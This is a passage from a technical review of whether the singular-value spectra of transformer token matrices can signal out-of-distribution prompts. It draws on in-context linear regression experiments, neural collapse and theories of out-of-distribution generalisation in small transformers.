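For a single prompt, the shortcut fails because it requires q/sinh(1/τ) to be much smaller than 1. At 200 tokens and a width of 4,096, that quantity is about 39 even with a range of only two tokens. If the 4,096 columns are instead treated as the samples, and are independent of one another, they are enough to estimate the 200 × 200 table of correlations between tokens quite accurately, so the spectrum of Z largely matches the spectrum of that table. With a range of ten tokens, the table's largest eigenvalue is about 20 and its smallest about 0.05.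 Noise with no preferred direction in activation space would then produce a spectrum that falls by a factor of several hundred from its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, compared with 2.5 for independent tokens. A steep spectrum in one prompt may therefore reflect how slowly the vectors change along the text.

Mathematicians have relaxed the independence assumption, but not enough for the simple Marčenko-Pastur law to apply to text. Fleermann and Heiny (2022), in *Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Gaussian Observations with Uniform Correlation Decay*, proved that the law holds if all correlations shrink towards zero quickly enough as the matrix grows. Text does not meet this condition, because adding more of it does not weaken the correlation between neighbouring words. They also constructed a case in which the spectrum as a whole follows the law but the largest eigenvalue remains random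 even in the limit. So even when the law fits the bulk of a spectrum well, its upper edge may not be a reliable threshold for detecting signals. *On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) derives replacement laws for data with a specified linear dependence over time. Using them would first require a model of how token vectors depend on one another.

An empirical baseline avoids that requirement. It uses spectra from familiar prompts of the same length, at the same layer of the same model, which already include ordinary correlations between tokens. A departure from this baseline therefore can't be merely the result of neighbouring tokens resembling each other, though it can still come from differences in style, repetition or topic.

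## What does the spectrum show when the training distribution is known exactly?

In a synthetic regression experiment, researchers choose the training distribution, so they know exactly which prompts fall outside it. Hill and colleagues used this setting to compare small transformers with ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear relation to data. They examined the models' token matrices to see what changed when the predictions went wrong.

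### A model trained on half of the space

The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 256. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the architecture, which has about 9.5 million parameters, and the task. Each input x is a vector of 20 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and so is the hidden weight vector w. In each prompt, 40 example inputs alternate with their outputs as separate tokens, followed by a final input. Each output is padded with 19 zeros to match the length of an input. The model makes a prediction at every input, so one prompt yields 41 predictions, the first with no examples and the last with 40.

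Hill and colleagues trained the restricted model on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space. To construct the subspace, they drew a 20 × 10 matrix of Gaussian numbers and orthonormalized its columns to get a matrix Q. They then replaced each input x with QQᵀx, its projection onto the span of those columns. The vectors perpendicular to every vector in the training subspace form the 10-dimensional orthogonal subspace. They tested the model on new prompts with inputs from the training subspace, the orthogonal subspace and the full space. They also trained a control model with the same architecture on full-space prompts.

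An orthogonal prompt is no more complicated than a training prompt. Its inputs also fill 10 dimensions and have the same average length, and a rotation turns one kind of prompt into the other. Full-space inputs include directions that are new to the restricted model, and they are also larger, with an average squared length of 20 instead of 10.

Training began with easier prompts, with only 11 examples and with 15 of each input's 20 coordinates set to zero. Both restrictions were removed in stages over the first 30,000 of 500,000 training steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the zeroing came before or after the projection. If it came after, the restricted model was trained on some inputs outside its subspace early on, which would make its later failure on such inputs more striking.

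### Ordinary least squares as a yardstick

Ordinary least squares chooses the weight vector β that minimises the total squared error on the examples, Σ(y_i − β·x_i)². If the inputs are the rows of a matrix X and the outputs form a vector y, the solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the prediction for a new input x is β̂·x. In two dimensions, for example, an output of 3 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for the input (0, 1) are enough to fix β̂ = (3, 2), which predicts 8 for the input (2, 1). With the first example alone, infinitely many weight vectors fit and the inverse in the formula does not exist. The usual remedy, which Hill and colleagues adopt, is to take the shortest vector that fits. Here that is (3, 0), which predicts 6.

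The outputs in the main experiments contain no noise, so least squares makes no error once the examples span every direction the inputs can take. This takes 10 examples in either 10-dimensional subspace and 20 in the full space. Until then, its expected squared error starts at 10 or 20, respectively, and falls by 1 with each example.

Least squares also has no preferred directions. Its predictions depend on the inputs only through their dot products, which don't change when all the inputs in a prompt are rotated together. Some rotation maps the training subspace onto the orthogonal one, so least squares must do equally well on both. The same argument covers ridge regression and gradient descent starting from zero. A model that ran any of these methods from scratch on each prompt could not succeed in one subspace and fail in the other.

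### Familiar prompts: a small error that never reaches zero

Garg and colleagues had trained this architecture on full-space prompts and judged it comparable to least squares, whereas Hill and colleagues concluded that transformers do not learn least squares even on familiar prompts. They disagree mostly about how to interpret the same kind of result. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, Garg and colleagues' model had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares had an error of zero in both cases. The two error curves almost coincide on a linear plot, but Hill and colleagues emphasise the gap of several orders of magnitude that appears on a logarithmic one.

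That gap is weak evidence about which method the model uses, because any method accurate to only three or four digits will have a much larger error than an exact one. In Hill and colleagues' tests, ridge regression, a textbook method, also had an error several orders of magnitude above that of least squares.

Adding layers does not close the gap between transformers and least squares. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The squared error stopped improving at around 10⁻⁸, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times lower, at the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The researchers traced the problem to multiplication and found that an eight-layer transformer trained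 only to multiply pairs of numbers did not get its error below 10⁻⁶. They also proved that a single layer of standard attention with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. A transformer that approximated least squares would therefore still be less accurate than least squares on noise-free data.

Transformers can, in principle, perform least-squares regression in context. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate for a very simple regression problem, and reports that trained models mainly use the same mechanism, combined with something else. The title of Hill and colleagues' paper, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, is therefore best read as a claim about the models they trained.

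### Orthogonal prompts: a failure that least squares cannot have

The out-of-distribution results are much stronger evidence. The restricted model predicted well in the training subspace and badly in the orthogonal one, which only a method with preferred directions can do. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference to performance.

To see how the failure sets in, Hill and colleagues blended the two parts of each input:

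x = t·x_A + (1 − t)·x_B,

where x_A is the part in the training subspace, x_B is the part in the orthogonal one, and t runs from 1 down to 0. The error rose gradually as t fell. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the error of GPT-2-style models grows with the angle between the test subspace and the training subspace.

Hill and colleagues also used the blend to test a simple explanation, that the model runs least squares on x_A and ignores x_B. They computed what this method would predict by projecting the inputs onto the training subspace and leaving the outputs unchanged. The ignored part then acts like noise in the outputs, so even this method makes errors, with an expected squared error of about 3.4 at t = 0.5 after 40 examples. The transformer's errors followed a different curve, so the simple explanation fails. However, the blend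 changes the inputs' length as well as their direction. Their average squared length is 5 at t = 0.5, half its value at either end.

These models are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. When Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs by factors between 0.5 and 10, the errors of least squares and ridge regression barely changed, but those of transformers trained at a single scale grew quickly as the factor moved away from 1. A model trained on factors of 1, 2 and 3 together was much less affected. Garg and colleagues had found that tripling the inputs raised their model's error from 0.0006 to 0.58, while tripling the hidden weights raised it only to 0.028. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold increase in scale multiplied the squared error by 10⁸. If a method's predictions are proportional to the outputs in the prompt, making those outputs ten times larger multiplies its squared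 error by only 100.

These failures rule out a model that recomputes (XᵀX)⁻¹ for each prompt. A model could instead have stored part of the calculation in its weights during training. *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) describes such a design, in which the weights contain the inverse covariance of the training inputs and only Xᵀy comes from the prompt. If the test inputs have covariance Σ_test instead of Σ_train, the factor Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test distorts the predictions. For the restricted model, training never determines what the stored matrix does to vectors in the orthogonal subspace. If that matrix maps them to zero, the model predicts zero for every orthogonal prompt, with an expected squared error of 10.

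One step of this kind does not fully describe the transformers. With 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, it would leave a squared error of about 10.5, while Garg and colleagues' model reached 0.012 on the same scale (0.0006 multiplied by 20). But *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses a version with many layers and finds that it also becomes brittle when all its training prompts share one input covariance. So the restricted model may have learned something close to least squares, specialised to its training inputs.

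An experiment by Hill and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it on noise-free prompts. It performed about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and a transformer trained without noise. Garg and colleagues note that ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible method for noisy outputs of this kind. The model had learned a rule that suited its training data and kept using it after the noise was gone.

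### From token matrices to a signature

For the spectral analysis, Hill and colleagues drew 128 prompts from each of the three distributions and computed the singular value decomposition of each prompt's 41 × 256 token matrix.

In the restricted model, familiar prompts had two dominant singular values followed by a steep drop, and their spectra varied little from prompt to prompt. The orthogonal and full-space prompts had flatter spectra that varied much more. Their singular values were also generally higher, so these prompts had more total energy as well as spreading it over more directions. A detector that measured only vector length might therefore catch some of them, but the paper does not include that comparison.

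Hill and colleagues next compared each prompt's singular directions with the canonical ones for its distribution. The cosines between directions with the same index (C₁, C₂, …) form the prompt's alignment vector. For familiar prompts, the first two entries were close to 1, so nearly all of these prompts had the same two leading directions, the spectral signature. For the other two distributions, the leading directions varied from prompt to prompt.

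The paper's plots of these cosines compare each prompt with the canonical directions of its own distribution. The low values for orthogonal prompts therefore show that those prompts differ from one another, not that they differ from the training prompts. If the orthogonal prompts had all shared two new directions at right angles to the familiar ones, they would have scored close to 1. The flat spectrum alone can also produce low cosines, because directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable.

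The detection test avoids the first of these problems because it uses the canonical directions of the training subspace for every prompt. Hill and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to the pairs (C₁, C₂) from some of the training-subspace prompts. They then counted how many held-out prompts fell inside its 95 percent region, and repeated this 20 times. The percentages below are means, with standard deviations across the repeats.

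| Model | Training-subspace prompts inside | Orthogonal prompts inside |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted (trained on the training subspace) | 94.45 ± 4.29 | 19.39 ± 12.46 |
| Control (trained on the full space) | 91.48 ± 3.63 | 92.9 ± 1.54 |

For the restricted model, the test flags about 81 percent of orthogonal prompts and falsely flags fewer than 6 percent of familiar ones. The share of orthogonal prompts it misses varies a lot between repeats. One possible reason is that the familiar cosines cluster just below 1, where a Gaussian fits poorly and a few atypical prompts can enlarge the region considerably.

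Singular directions have arbitrary signs, which could have invalidated the test. If the first two cosines had switched at random between 1 and −1, the fitted region would have been wide enough to include almost any prompt. The result for the restricted model shows that this did not happen there. Random signs would also have given the control model high percentages in both columns, but they would have pulled its average cosines towards zero, and the plotted averages for the first two directions are high.

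### What the control model rules out

The control model rules out two other explanations for the 19 percent. The canonical directions and the Gaussian both came from training-subspace prompts, so any other group of prompts might have fallen outside the region because it wasn't used to define the region. Or prompts from that orthogonal subspace might have unstable directions in every transformer of this design. The control's canonical directions and Gaussian came from the same subspace, and its test prompts came from the same two distributions, yet orthogonal prompts fell inside the region as often as the others. The two models differed only in their training data and random starting weights.

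The control does not establish that the signature marks membership of the training distribution, because the signature appeared even though both groups of prompts are, strictly speaking, out-of-distribution for the control model too. Forty random inputs from a 20-dimensional space have essentially no chance of all lying in a 10-dimensional subspace, and the inputs in these prompts are also shorter on average than the ones the control trained on.

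Garg and colleagues had found that a model trained on the full space handles such prompts well. When they drew all the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace and rescaled them to the usual length, the error after 40 examples was 0.00057, almost the same as on ordinary prompts. Training on the full space had covered every direction in the subspace, which explains this result better than Hill and colleagues' suggestion that the earlier model coped with shifts because they occurred within the prompt, between the examples and the final input. Some of Garg and colleagues' tests did include shifts within the prompt, but in this one all the inputs shifted together.

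The signature was present where the model could probably solve the problem and absent where it could not. It may therefore indicate that the model's learned procedure works on a prompt, whether or not the prompt could have come from the training data. For a warning system, this might be more useful to know than whether the distribution has shifted.

### How the directions relate to the prediction

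These models compute the prediction at each input as the dot product of the residual-stream vector with a single 256-dimensional readout vector, f. Hill and colleagues measured how much of f's squared length lies along each prompt's singular directions in the restricted model. The first two directions accounted for 89.7 percent on familiar prompts and 35.2 percent on orthogonal prompts, compared with an average of 0.8 percent for a randomly chosen plane. The next eight accounted for 0.8 percent on familiar prompts and 38.8 percent on orthogonal prompts.

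This is better evidence of a real change in direction than the index-wise cosines. It sums squared components over both leading directions, so reversing their signs or swapping their order would not change it. If the second and third singular values were nearly equal, however, the leading plane would be poorly determined, which could contribute to the drop.

The figures also suggest how a changed spectrum could harm the prediction. In a familiar prompt, energy in the third to tenth directions hardly affects the output, because those directions are almost perpendicular to f. In an orthogonal prompt, much of f lies along them, so variation in those directions changes the output. Language models may behave differently. Their readout must score tens of thousands of possible tokens, and Guda's results suggest that it need not align with the strongest directions.

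Hill and colleagues also tested how much of the prediction depends on the canonical plane by discarding everything outside it. The plane contained 98.5 percent of the token matrix's overall length in the restricted model and 97 percent in the control, or 97 and 94 percent of the energy (the squared length). The predictions changed by a mean squared difference of 0.195 in the restricted model and 0.09 in the control, which they describe as preserving nearly all of the prediction.

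The change is small relative to the outputs, whose variance is 10 in the subspaces and 20 in the full space, but large relative to the models' accuracy. The same architecture has a squared error of about 0.012 after 40 examples, so discarding the low-energy directions would introduce an error several times greater than the model's usual error. The comparison is rough, because 0.09 and 0.195 are averages over predictions with few examples as well as many. Even so, the low-energy directions seem to contribute much of the models' precision.

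These results don't establish that losing the signature causes the errors. A direct test would project the vectors of an orthogonal prompt back onto the familiar plane and check whether the prediction improves. The paper reports how far its projection moved the predictions, but not whether they got closer to the correct answers.

### Does weaker alignment go with larger errors?

To relate the signature to performance, Hill and colleagues compared each prompt's C₁² + C₂², which is 2 for perfect alignment and 0 for none, with its average squared error over all 41 predictions. The correlation across familiar and orthogonal prompts together was −0.557 (p = 1.92 × 10⁻⁴¹), so a linear fit accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in error. The p-value corresponds to roughly 490 prompts, so this analysis must have used more than 128 from each distribution.

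Alignment and error are clearly negatively correlated in the pooled data, but the source of the correlation is unclear. Orthogonal prompts as a group have weaker alignment and larger errors than familiar prompts, which would produce a negative correlation even if alignment and error were unrelated within each group. Two groups of equal size whose averages differ by about 2.2 within-group standard deviations on both measures would give a correlation of this size with no relation inside either group.

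Statisticians have known about this problem for over a century. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls it Yule's association paradox when the aggregate shows an association that is absent within the subgroups. The pooled correlation can even have the wrong sign. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) gives the example of a well-known set of iris measurements, where longer sepals tend to be wider within each species, but sepal length and width are negatively correlated overall because species with longer sepals on average tend to have narrower ones. Subtracting each species' average before computing the correlation corrects for this. Doing the same with each group of regression prompts would show whether alignment predicts which familiar prompts the model will get wrong, a much more demanding claim than that alignment distinguishes the two groups.

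Even within a group, a prompt's average error depends partly on the problem. Perfect least squares would average an error of about 1.3 on a familiar prompt, because it would make the first ten predictions from fewer than ten examples. A model that always predicted zero would average 10 on orthogonal prompts, and more on those with a long hidden weight vector. Dividing each prompt's error by the squared length of its relevant weights would remove the variation due to length.

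The paper defines the alignment vector using the canonical directions of the prompt's own distribution. If the correlation follows that definition, it measures an orthogonal prompt's agreement with other orthogonal prompts, and it cannot be computed for a new prompt of unknown origin. A deployed monitor would have to use the training distribution's directions for every prompt, as the Gaussian test does.

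### Shifted tasks instead of shifted inputs

Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with inputs that ranged over the full space in both training and testing. They confined the hidden weight vectors to a 10-dimensional subspace during training and drew them from the orthogonal subspace for the test. The model again fell short of least squares on familiar prompts and did much worse on shifted ones. Its error grew gradually when they blended familiar weights with unfamiliar ones.

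The signature also appeared in the model whose training distribution is known exactly. For familiar prompts, the singular values dropped sharply after the second. But more than two directions stayed fixed from prompt to prompt, so the number of shared directions depends on the training distribution. The paper gives no detection rates for this model.

In this version, the failure is weaker evidence against the idea of a regression rule, because least squares restricted to the training subspace would also fail when the weights came from outside it. If the weights always lie in a known 10-dimensional subspace, a method that exploits this needs only 10 examples, while ordinary least squares needs 20. The transformers did exploit it. In models trained with weights from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace.

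Hill and colleagues estimated the weight vector that one of these models was implicitly using. They kept the examples fixed, varied the final input, and fitted a linear function to the model's predictions. The part of the estimated vector in the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the part in the orthogonal subspace. A built-in restriction would produce this imbalance, but the sizes are harder to explain. A weight vector drawn from the training subspace has an average length of about 3.1, and an accurate model should come close to that. Hill and colleagues do not specify which weights generated the prompts for this estimate.

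All the spectral results for regression come from one small architecture and from the vectors just before the readout, where the model has only a single number left to compute. Earlier layers, in which the model still has to infer the regression weights, might have a different signature or none. The 20 repeats of the detection test appear to reuse the same trained models, so they do not measure how much the result would vary with another random subspace or training run. Beyond regression, Hill and colleagues ran only a preliminary test, with ciphers on Qwen3-4B.

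The detection rates also cover only the most extreme shift, in which the inputs have no component in the training subspace. Hill and colleagues blended familiar and unfamiliar inputs to measure prediction error but did not report the spectra of the blends. It is therefore unknown whether the signature fades gradually as the error rises or persists until the predictions are already poor.

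## Why should training fix a few directions, and which shifts break them?

Hill and colleagues measured the signature in trained models but did not establish how it develops during training. The simplest explanation is that their transformer has to produce only one number at each input, and a number can vary along a single direction in activation space.

### One number needs few directions

Networks that predict numbers tend to use few directions. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained non-transformer networks on six data sets covering simulated robots, simulated driving and age estimation from photographs. When a network predicted n numbers, its vectors just before the readout ended up almost entirely within n directions, so with one target they fell close to a line. The researchers called this neural regression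 collapse.

Their explanation rests on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. They simplify the problem by treating the vector h before the readout as a free variable with a penalty on its squared length. The prediction is Wh plus a constant, where W has one row per target. Any h is the sum of a part in the span of those rows and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds nothing to Wh but increases the penalty, so it is zero in the best solution. Without a penalty, it could take any value. In their experiments, too, collapse was absent without weight decay and appeared with a small amount.

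In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found the same pattern in several layers before the last. The number of directions depended on the number of independent targets, not the number of outputs. One network predicted four run times of the same GPU program. These are so closely correlated that they amount to about one number, and the network's later layers used about one direction. A driving network with too little weight decay predicted well but did not collapse.

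This account predicts one leading direction for Hill and colleagues' model, but they found two. The architecture may explain the second. GPT-2-style transformers normally apply layer normalisation just before the readout, which puts all the vectors on a sphere, up to a learned rescaling and shift. A straight line meets this surface in at most two points, so vectors on one line could encode at most two different predictions. A continuous range of predictions needs at least a plane, in which the vectors can move along an arc. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes a similar shape in networks with two targets, where the vectors can lie close to a plane but have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The second direction could also come from the average token vector, because Hill and colleagues did not centre their matrices.

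Weight decay explains their model less well. They compared values of 0 and 10⁻⁶ and found no appreciable difference in performance, though they don't report whether the spectrum changed. At their learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the larger value shrinks the weights by only about 0.005 percent over all of training, so if the other directions stayed small, something else was probably responsible.

The size of the output is also the same for every prompt, so it can't explain on its own why orthogonal prompts have flatter spectra. But the penalty argument applies only to vectors that occur in training, so it gives no reason for an unfamiliar prompt's vectors to stay in the span of the readout. The model with restricted tasks is harder to explain. It also predicted one number but had more than two shared directions, so the training tasks must have mattered as well.

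### Many thousands of possible tokens

Language models are closer to classifiers because they choose among tokens. When a classifier with C classes collapses, its class averages spread out as evenly as possible and fill C − 1 dimensions, so three classes form a triangle in a plane. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out that this arrangement requires C to be at most d + 1, where d is the model's width. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its tokens cannot all be equally far apart, and every available dimension could be useful.

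An experiment by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* supports this. When they kept only the ten strongest directions of variation between prompts, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four answer options, fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent in Pythia-1B and from 97.0 to 15.5 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect.

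In the regression models, by contrast, two directions preserved most of the prediction. So if a language model's prompts share a few leading directions, the size of its output is probably not why, and losing those directions doesn't necessarily harm its answers.

### Tasks from one subspace or several

The range of training tasks explains more specifically which shifts cause errors. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax. The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors in all d dimensions, but the hidden weight vectors w that define the training tasks come from an r-dimensional subspace, so their covariance matrix has low rank. Test tasks come from another r-dimensional subspace at an angle θ to the first. Only the tasks shift, as in Hill and colleagues' second experiment.

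After training, the layer's prediction for a new input x reduces to

ŷ = xᵀA · (1/m) Σ y_i x_i,

where m is the number of examples in the prompt and A is a matrix fixed by training. As m grows, the average of y_i x_i approaches w, so the prediction approaches xᵀAw. This is one step of gradient descent from zero, adjusted by A. Whether the model can handle a new task depends on what A does to w.

With a single training subspace and long prompts, A becomes the projection onto that subspace. Take two dimensions, with every training task on the horizontal axis, such as (1, 0) or (−2, 0). A then keeps the first coordinate of w and deletes the second. If a prompt's true task is (1, √3), at 60 degrees to the axis, the model behaves as if it were (1, 0). For the input (1, 1) it predicts 1, but the correct answer is about 2.73. More examples won't help, because they only improve the estimate of w,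 and A still deletes half of its coordinates. In general, the expected squared error for very long prompts is

r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. At 90 degrees the error is r + σ², no better than always predicting zero.

Now suppose that half of the training tasks lie on the horizontal axis and half on the vertical axis. With long prompts, A becomes the identity matrix, and the model recovers (1, √3) even though no training task had two non-zero coordinates. This happens because the predictor's expected squared error is quadratic in w, so the tasks affect training only through their average covariance. That covariance is the same, up to scale, as for tasks spread evenly over all angles, so with long prompts both sets of tasks lead to the same A.

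The main theorem turns this into a guarantee for prompts of finite length. It assumes that the two training subspaces are perpendicular and equally common, that the layer has the weights that minimise its training loss, and that test prompts have at least as many examples as the n in training prompts. In the limit where the tasks lie exactly in their subspaces, the expected squared error is below σ² + δ at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees if

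n > (2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1),

for any tolerance δ between 0 and r. In the two-dimensional example without noise, a tolerance of 0.1 requires more than 27 examples. For 10-dimensional subspaces it requires more than 2,079, because a single gradient step uses its examples inefficiently. The theorem extends to K perpendicular subspaces, with K in place of the 2, and then covers blends of all of them. Wider coverage therefore takes longer prompts.

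Kwon and colleagues also tested a small GPT-2-style model with 20-dimensional inputs and 5-dimensional task subspaces. After training on one subspace, its error at each angle matched the formula. After training on two, its error fell almost to zero at all angles once the prompts were long enough. The theory did not guarantee this, because a nonlinear model could have learned that every task lies in one subspace or the other, and then failed at the angles between them. The pattern also held for curves. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) did worse as the test functions moved away from that curve, while one trained separately on multiples of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx) also did well on mixtures of them.

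*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), an earlier analysis of linear attention, concluded that the trained layer tolerates new tasks but not new input distributions. The two results are compatible because the training tasks in that analysis covered every direction, so no new task could fall outside their span. The layer does not tolerate new input distributions because A also corrects for the covariance of the training inputs.

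The theory concerns predictions and does not derive the spectrum of a token matrix. But it explains why Hill and colleagues' orthogonal tasks were so difficult. Those tasks had no component in the training subspace, which is the worst case in the formula.

### How much of the task space must training cover?

A full transformer sometimes needs more than training tasks that cover the span. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined each task by a 10-dimensional weight vector of length 1, so the tasks were points on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. They increased the cap's half-angle from one model to the next, in 15-degree steps from 15 degrees to 180 degrees (the whole sphere). Each prompt had 50 examples.

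Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, which was up to 60 degrees from the nearest training task. Noise in the outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. Changing the number of dimensions or layers did not change it much.

Kwon and colleagues' theory does not predict this threshold. The tasks in even a 15-degree cap span all ten dimensions. A 90-degree cap is half the sphere, and its tasks have exactly the same average covariance, measured from the origin, as those of the whole sphere. A predictor of the form xᵀA · (1/m) Σ y_i x_i would therefore do as well after training on half the sphere as on all of it. Goddard and colleagues' transformers needed more than half, so they must have learned something about the training tasks beyond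 their covariance.

Given only a few examples of a familiar task, models trained on narrow caps predicted better than ordinary least squares because they could rule out most of the sphere in advance. A Bayes-optimal predictor, which combines the examples with exact knowledge of the cap, would always infer a task inside the cap and so do badly outside it. The transformers did better than this predictor on tasks far from the cap, so in this setting they generalised because they had learned the training distribution imperfectly.

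Generalisation also depended on the number of distinct training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. When a few tasks were scattered over a wide cap, the models fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap, so a broad range of tasks is not enough if it has large gaps. With more tasks, models trained on a narrow cap generalised only within it, while those trained on a wide cap generalised everywhere.

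They suggest that Hill and colleagues' models failed on orthogonal tasks because those tasks have an inner product of zero with the training tasks. A better explanation seems to be that the orthogonal tasks were outside the span of the training tasks. A task near the opposite pole is within that span, even though its strongly negative inner product with tasks around the first pole makes it unlike them.

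### Do transformers run a regression algorithm?

Researchers have disagreed about whether transformers solve these prompts with a standard regression algorithm. Garg and colleagues based their argument on error curves that resembled those of least squares. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform gradient descent and ridge regression, and found that trained models behaved similarly. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a construction that approximates ridge regression to any precision, with least squares as a special case. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention model that computes the exact solution to a simple regression problem, including the division the formula requires.

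Constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues addressed this by comparing trained models with gradient descent on shifted prompts. They changed the scale of the inputs and tasks, and drew inputs from distributions absent from training. The trained models and gradient descent had very similar errors, although the match weakened in deeper models. Such tests are important because rival methods often give similar predictions on prompts like those in training. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* left the study of out-of-distribution prediction points to later work.

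The critics also rely on shifted prompts. Besides Hill and colleagues' experiments, they can cite Liu and colleagues' tests with shifted targets, in which a 12-layer transformer was far more brittle than gradient descent. A different architecture, BaseConv, had one ten-thousandth of the transformer's error on such targets when applied iteratively.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "gradient descent", which covers methods that respond differently to shift. One step from zero estimates w as a fixed step size times the average of y_i x_i. Tripling every input x_i also triples y_i, so the estimate becomes nine times as large even though the task is the same. Sensitivity to scale therefore counts against least squares and against gradient descent run to convergence, but not against a few steps of fixed size. A learned matrix A can also give the method preferred directions.

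The table compares these methods when training covers only some of the inputs, tasks or scales. "Works" means the method performs about as well as it does on familiar prompts with enough examples.

| Method | Inputs from a new subspace | New tasks inside the training span | Tasks outside the training span | Inputs three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Works | Works | Works | Works |
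| A few plain gradient steps | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| One gradient step with a learned matrix | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Bayes-optimal for the training tasks | Works | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Trained transformers | Fail | Work if training is diverse enough | Fail | Fail |

The learned matrix comes closest to the transformers' pattern. A single step is too inaccurate to be the whole mechanism, and it does not explain the 120-degree threshold. But a version with many steps, each specialised to the training data, could reconcile the two sides, because it would resemble gradient descent on prompts that suit those steps and fail on others.

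### How the directions change during training

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) gives an exact solution for how linear attention learns these directions during training, assuming that the inputs and tasks share the same principal directions. The time needed to learn a direction is roughly proportional to 1/s², where s is the variance of the training inputs along it, so a direction with twice the variance takes about a quarter of the time. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before the model learns each slower direction. If the training inputs have no variance along a direction, the weights for it stay at their starting values.

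A similar effect might explain the flat spectra that Hill and colleagues found for orthogonal prompts. Their restricted training inputs had no variance in the orthogonal subspace, so training may have done little to organise the weights that respond to it. Inputs from that subspace could then scatter the token vectors over many directions. This is a conjecture, since the exact solution covers a much simpler model, and Hill and colleagues leave the question of how the signature emerges during training to future work.

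Models also first learn the directions that several kinds of task share. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* analyses a linear-attention layer trained on two families of tasks with partly overlapping subspaces. The layer learns the overlap first, because both families provide signal for it, and then learns the rest quickly. This can shorten the slow initial phase by about 17 percent compared with training on a single family that spans the same space.

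Large language models change in a less orderly way during training. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and took the last token's vector from the final layer. They computed the effective rank of these vectors' covariance matrix, which reflects variation between texts, not between the tokens of one prompt.

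The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold and later declined as the variance became more concentrated in the leading directions. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so these phases can't be seen in the loss curve. In OLMo-2 7B, the effective rank grew and shrank again late in training.

The phases coincided with changes in ability. During expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble the statistics of short word sequences in their training data. This resemblance levelled off or declined slightly during compression, when the models made most of their gains on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases.

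Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a toy classifier with linear features. It appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions. In the classifier, the common classes separate first and spread out. By the time the rare classes begin to separate, no dimensions are free, so the model reuses existing directions, and the strongest one grows fastest. When either condition was missing, the representation expanded and then levelled off. Having a vocabulary larger than the model's width may therefore affect how the spectrum develops as well as how many directions the trained model needs.

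Fine-tuning changes the spectrum again. In a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning on example responses raised the effective rank, and so did direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers lowered the effective rank. The reinforcement-trained model solved more competition mathematics problems than the model it started from when allowed 16 attempts, but fewer when allowed 256, which suggests that its solutions had become less varied.

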